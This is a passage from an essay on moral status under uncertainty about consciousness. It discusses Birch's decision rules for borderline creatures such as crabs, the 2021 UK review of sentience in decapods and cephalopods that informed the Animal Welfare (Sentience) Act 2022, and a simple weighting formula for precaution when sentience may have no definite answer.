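Birch keeps the link between consciousness and ethics, relying on a cautious form of the common view, which he calls the "higher priority principle". If a creature consciously experiences what is good or bad for it, its interests deserve more priority than those of a creature that behaves the same way but is not conscious. The principle leaves open whether unconscious creatures have any claim on us. If there is no fact about whether a crab, a bird or perhaps a future robot is conscious, there is also no fact about whether it deserves this extra priority.

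A person must still decide how to treat a crab. Birch says there may be no fact about what she is obliged to do, but he treats how she should decide as a separate question. He considers four rules for deciding. Suppose she can save either a mouse or a crab from a painful injury, and that the mouse is definitely conscious because it has everything that "conscious" might refer to.

| Rule | What it means for the mouse and the crab | Difficulty |
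|---|---|---|
| Choose freely, then be consistent | She may treat the crab as conscious or as unconscious, but must treat similar animals the same way from then on. | A vast number of later decisions depend on one arbitrary choice. |
| Treat the crab as fully conscious | The crab's pain counts as much as the same pain in the mouse. | The rule ignores the fact that only the mouse is definitely conscious. |
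| Protect the crab, but put definite cases first | The mouse's interests always win, however many crabs there are. | It favours animals simply because their brains are like ours. |
| Protect the crab, but give it less weight | The mouse counts for more, but enough crabs can outweigh it. | It has the same bias, and nobody knows what the weight should be. |

To show what is wrong with favouring brains like ours, Birch imagines that a species of bird evolves to think about ethics as well as humans do. These birds form a concept of consciousness from their own experiences. The concept definitely applies to other birds, but there is no fact about whether it applies to mammals. If the birds followed either of the last two rules, they could put a pigeon ahead of a human child, and their reasoning would be as good as ours.

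The example is effective because each side has applied its own concept correctly, and the priority it assigns depends on where that concept came from, not on anything that happens to the child or the pigeon. Someone who learns this might reasonably conclude that a gap in the concept is no reason to give the crab less priority, which would favour treating it as fully conscious. But the same reasoning seems to apply to any creature that meets even one acceptable standard for being conscious, however loose. Birch finds none of the four rules satisfactory, though he thinks either of the last two might do for a few borderline species.

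### Eight criteria and an Act of Parliament

Governments have acted while philosophers still disagree. In 2021 the British government had a bill on animal sentience before Parliament and commissioned a review of the evidence on two groups of invertebrates, decapods (such as crabs and lobsters) and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid). *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 scientific studies and assessed the animals against eight criteria. Five are the ones already mentioned for hermit crabs, from nociceptors to trade-offs. The other three are that painkillers or anaesthetics change how the animal responds to injury, that it learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation, and that it values painkillers when injured, as Crook's octopuses seemed to.

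The review concluded that both groups are probably sentient and recommended that the law protect all animals in both groups, including those with much weaker evidence of sentience. For example, nautiloids, a group of cephalopods with shells, met only one criterion with high confidence, according to the science and technology news site Refractor. The government confirmed on 19 November that it would extend the bill to the two groups, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

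The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* became law on 28 April 2022. It covers all vertebrates other than humans, all cephalopods and all decapods. The Act sets up a committee that examines whether ministers have properly considered the effects of their policies on animals, and ministers must reply to its reports. It does not ban boiling crabs alive. The *Commentary on provisions of Act* explains that a minister who considers some other invertebrate sentient may extend the Act to it, if both Houses of Parliament approve. The committee's web page, *Animal Sentience Committee*, says that its work concerns animal welfare, "not … the definition or philosophical meaning of animal sentience".

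A deflationist can accept nearly all of this. Crabs guard their wounds and octopuses seek out anaesthetic whether or not there is a further fact about what they feel. She will object only to the last step, from the eight criteria to the verdict "probably sentient". She may say that Parliament decided which animals to protect, and that it had good reasons because the review showed how much these animals have in common with mammals.

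But the review's grades can't be used directly as a measure of what an animal shares with us. An animal may score low because biologists have tested it and found little, or because hardly anyone has tested it. If sentience is a hidden fact, we have little evidence for it in either case. But the two cases are very different if we want to know how closely a nautiloid resembles a mammal, because in the second we don't know yet. A deflationist would therefore want the results reported separately for each criterion, with untested cases marked as untested.

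### Precaution when there may be nothing to be wrong about

People usually defend such laws as a precaution, in case the animals are sentient. Some philosophers quantify this by multiplying the chance that an animal is sentient by the harm it would suffer if it were. McClelland's agnosticism about machines allows that there may be a fact we cannot discover, so it still makes sense to worry about getting it wrong. If there is no fact, then, as Anthis complained, a 20% chance that crabs are sentient is not a chance of anything. Precaution also loses its point, because no discovery could ever show that we should have been more careful.

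Still, hardly anyone is entitled to be certain that there is no fact. Suppose a cook thinks there is a 20% chance that crabs are definitely sentient, a 20% chance that they definitely are not, and a 60% chance that the question has no answer. She still has an ordinary reason for caution, because crabs may definitely be suffering in her kitchen. To decide how much a crab's pain should count with her, she also needs to know how much it should count if the question has no answer. Call this weight *w*, where 1 means as much as the pain of a definitely sentient crab and 0 means not at all. If *p* is the chance that crabs are definitely sentient and *q* the chance that there is no fact, then:

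strength of the crab's claim = *p* + *w* × *q*

With the cook's figures, the claim is 0.2 if *w* is 0, 0.5 if *w* is one half, and 0.8 if *w* is 1. So *w* affects the result more than most experiments would. Birch's rules are in effect proposals about what *w* should be. Treating the crab as fully conscious sets *w* at 1, and giving it less weight sets *w* at some fraction. Choosing freely lets the cook pick 0 or 1, as long as she sticks to it. Always putting definite cases first makes *w* smaller than any positive fraction but still greater than 0.

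We can't calculate *w* by counting the acceptable ways of making "conscious" precise and finding the share of them that the crab meets, because there is no correct way to count them. If there are three and the crab meets one, *w* would be a third. But splitting one of the other two into two stricter versions would reduce the crab's share to a quarter, though nothing about the crab had changed.

Giving crabs half moral weight also differs from thinking there is a 50% chance that they feel pain, even when both produce the same result in a calculation. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance has a reason to fund research, because she could learn that she should do much more for crabs or nothing at all. If she gives them half weight because the question of whether they are sentient has no answer, no experiment on that question could change the weight.

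Research would still be worth funding, but on narrower questions, such as whether the crab brings information from its different senses together in one place, whether an injury keeps holding its attention after the danger has passed, and whether it would work to get a painkiller. These questions have answers, so experiments can raise or lower the chance of each. Frankish's profiles and Kammerer's grades of desire both suggest replacing the single chance of sentience with a set of chances like these, and then deciding how much each feature matters. Those who believe in moral facts will think this last step can be done well or badly. Others will see it as a choice about what to care about, which people can still make thoughtfully and consistently.

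In many practical cases, the exact value of *w* makes little difference. Stunning a crab before boiling it is cheap, and a restaurant boils many crabs, so even a small weight justifies stunning them. The value matters much more when helping crabs would harm animals that are definitely sentient, for example if a new trap were gentler on crabs but drowned more seals.
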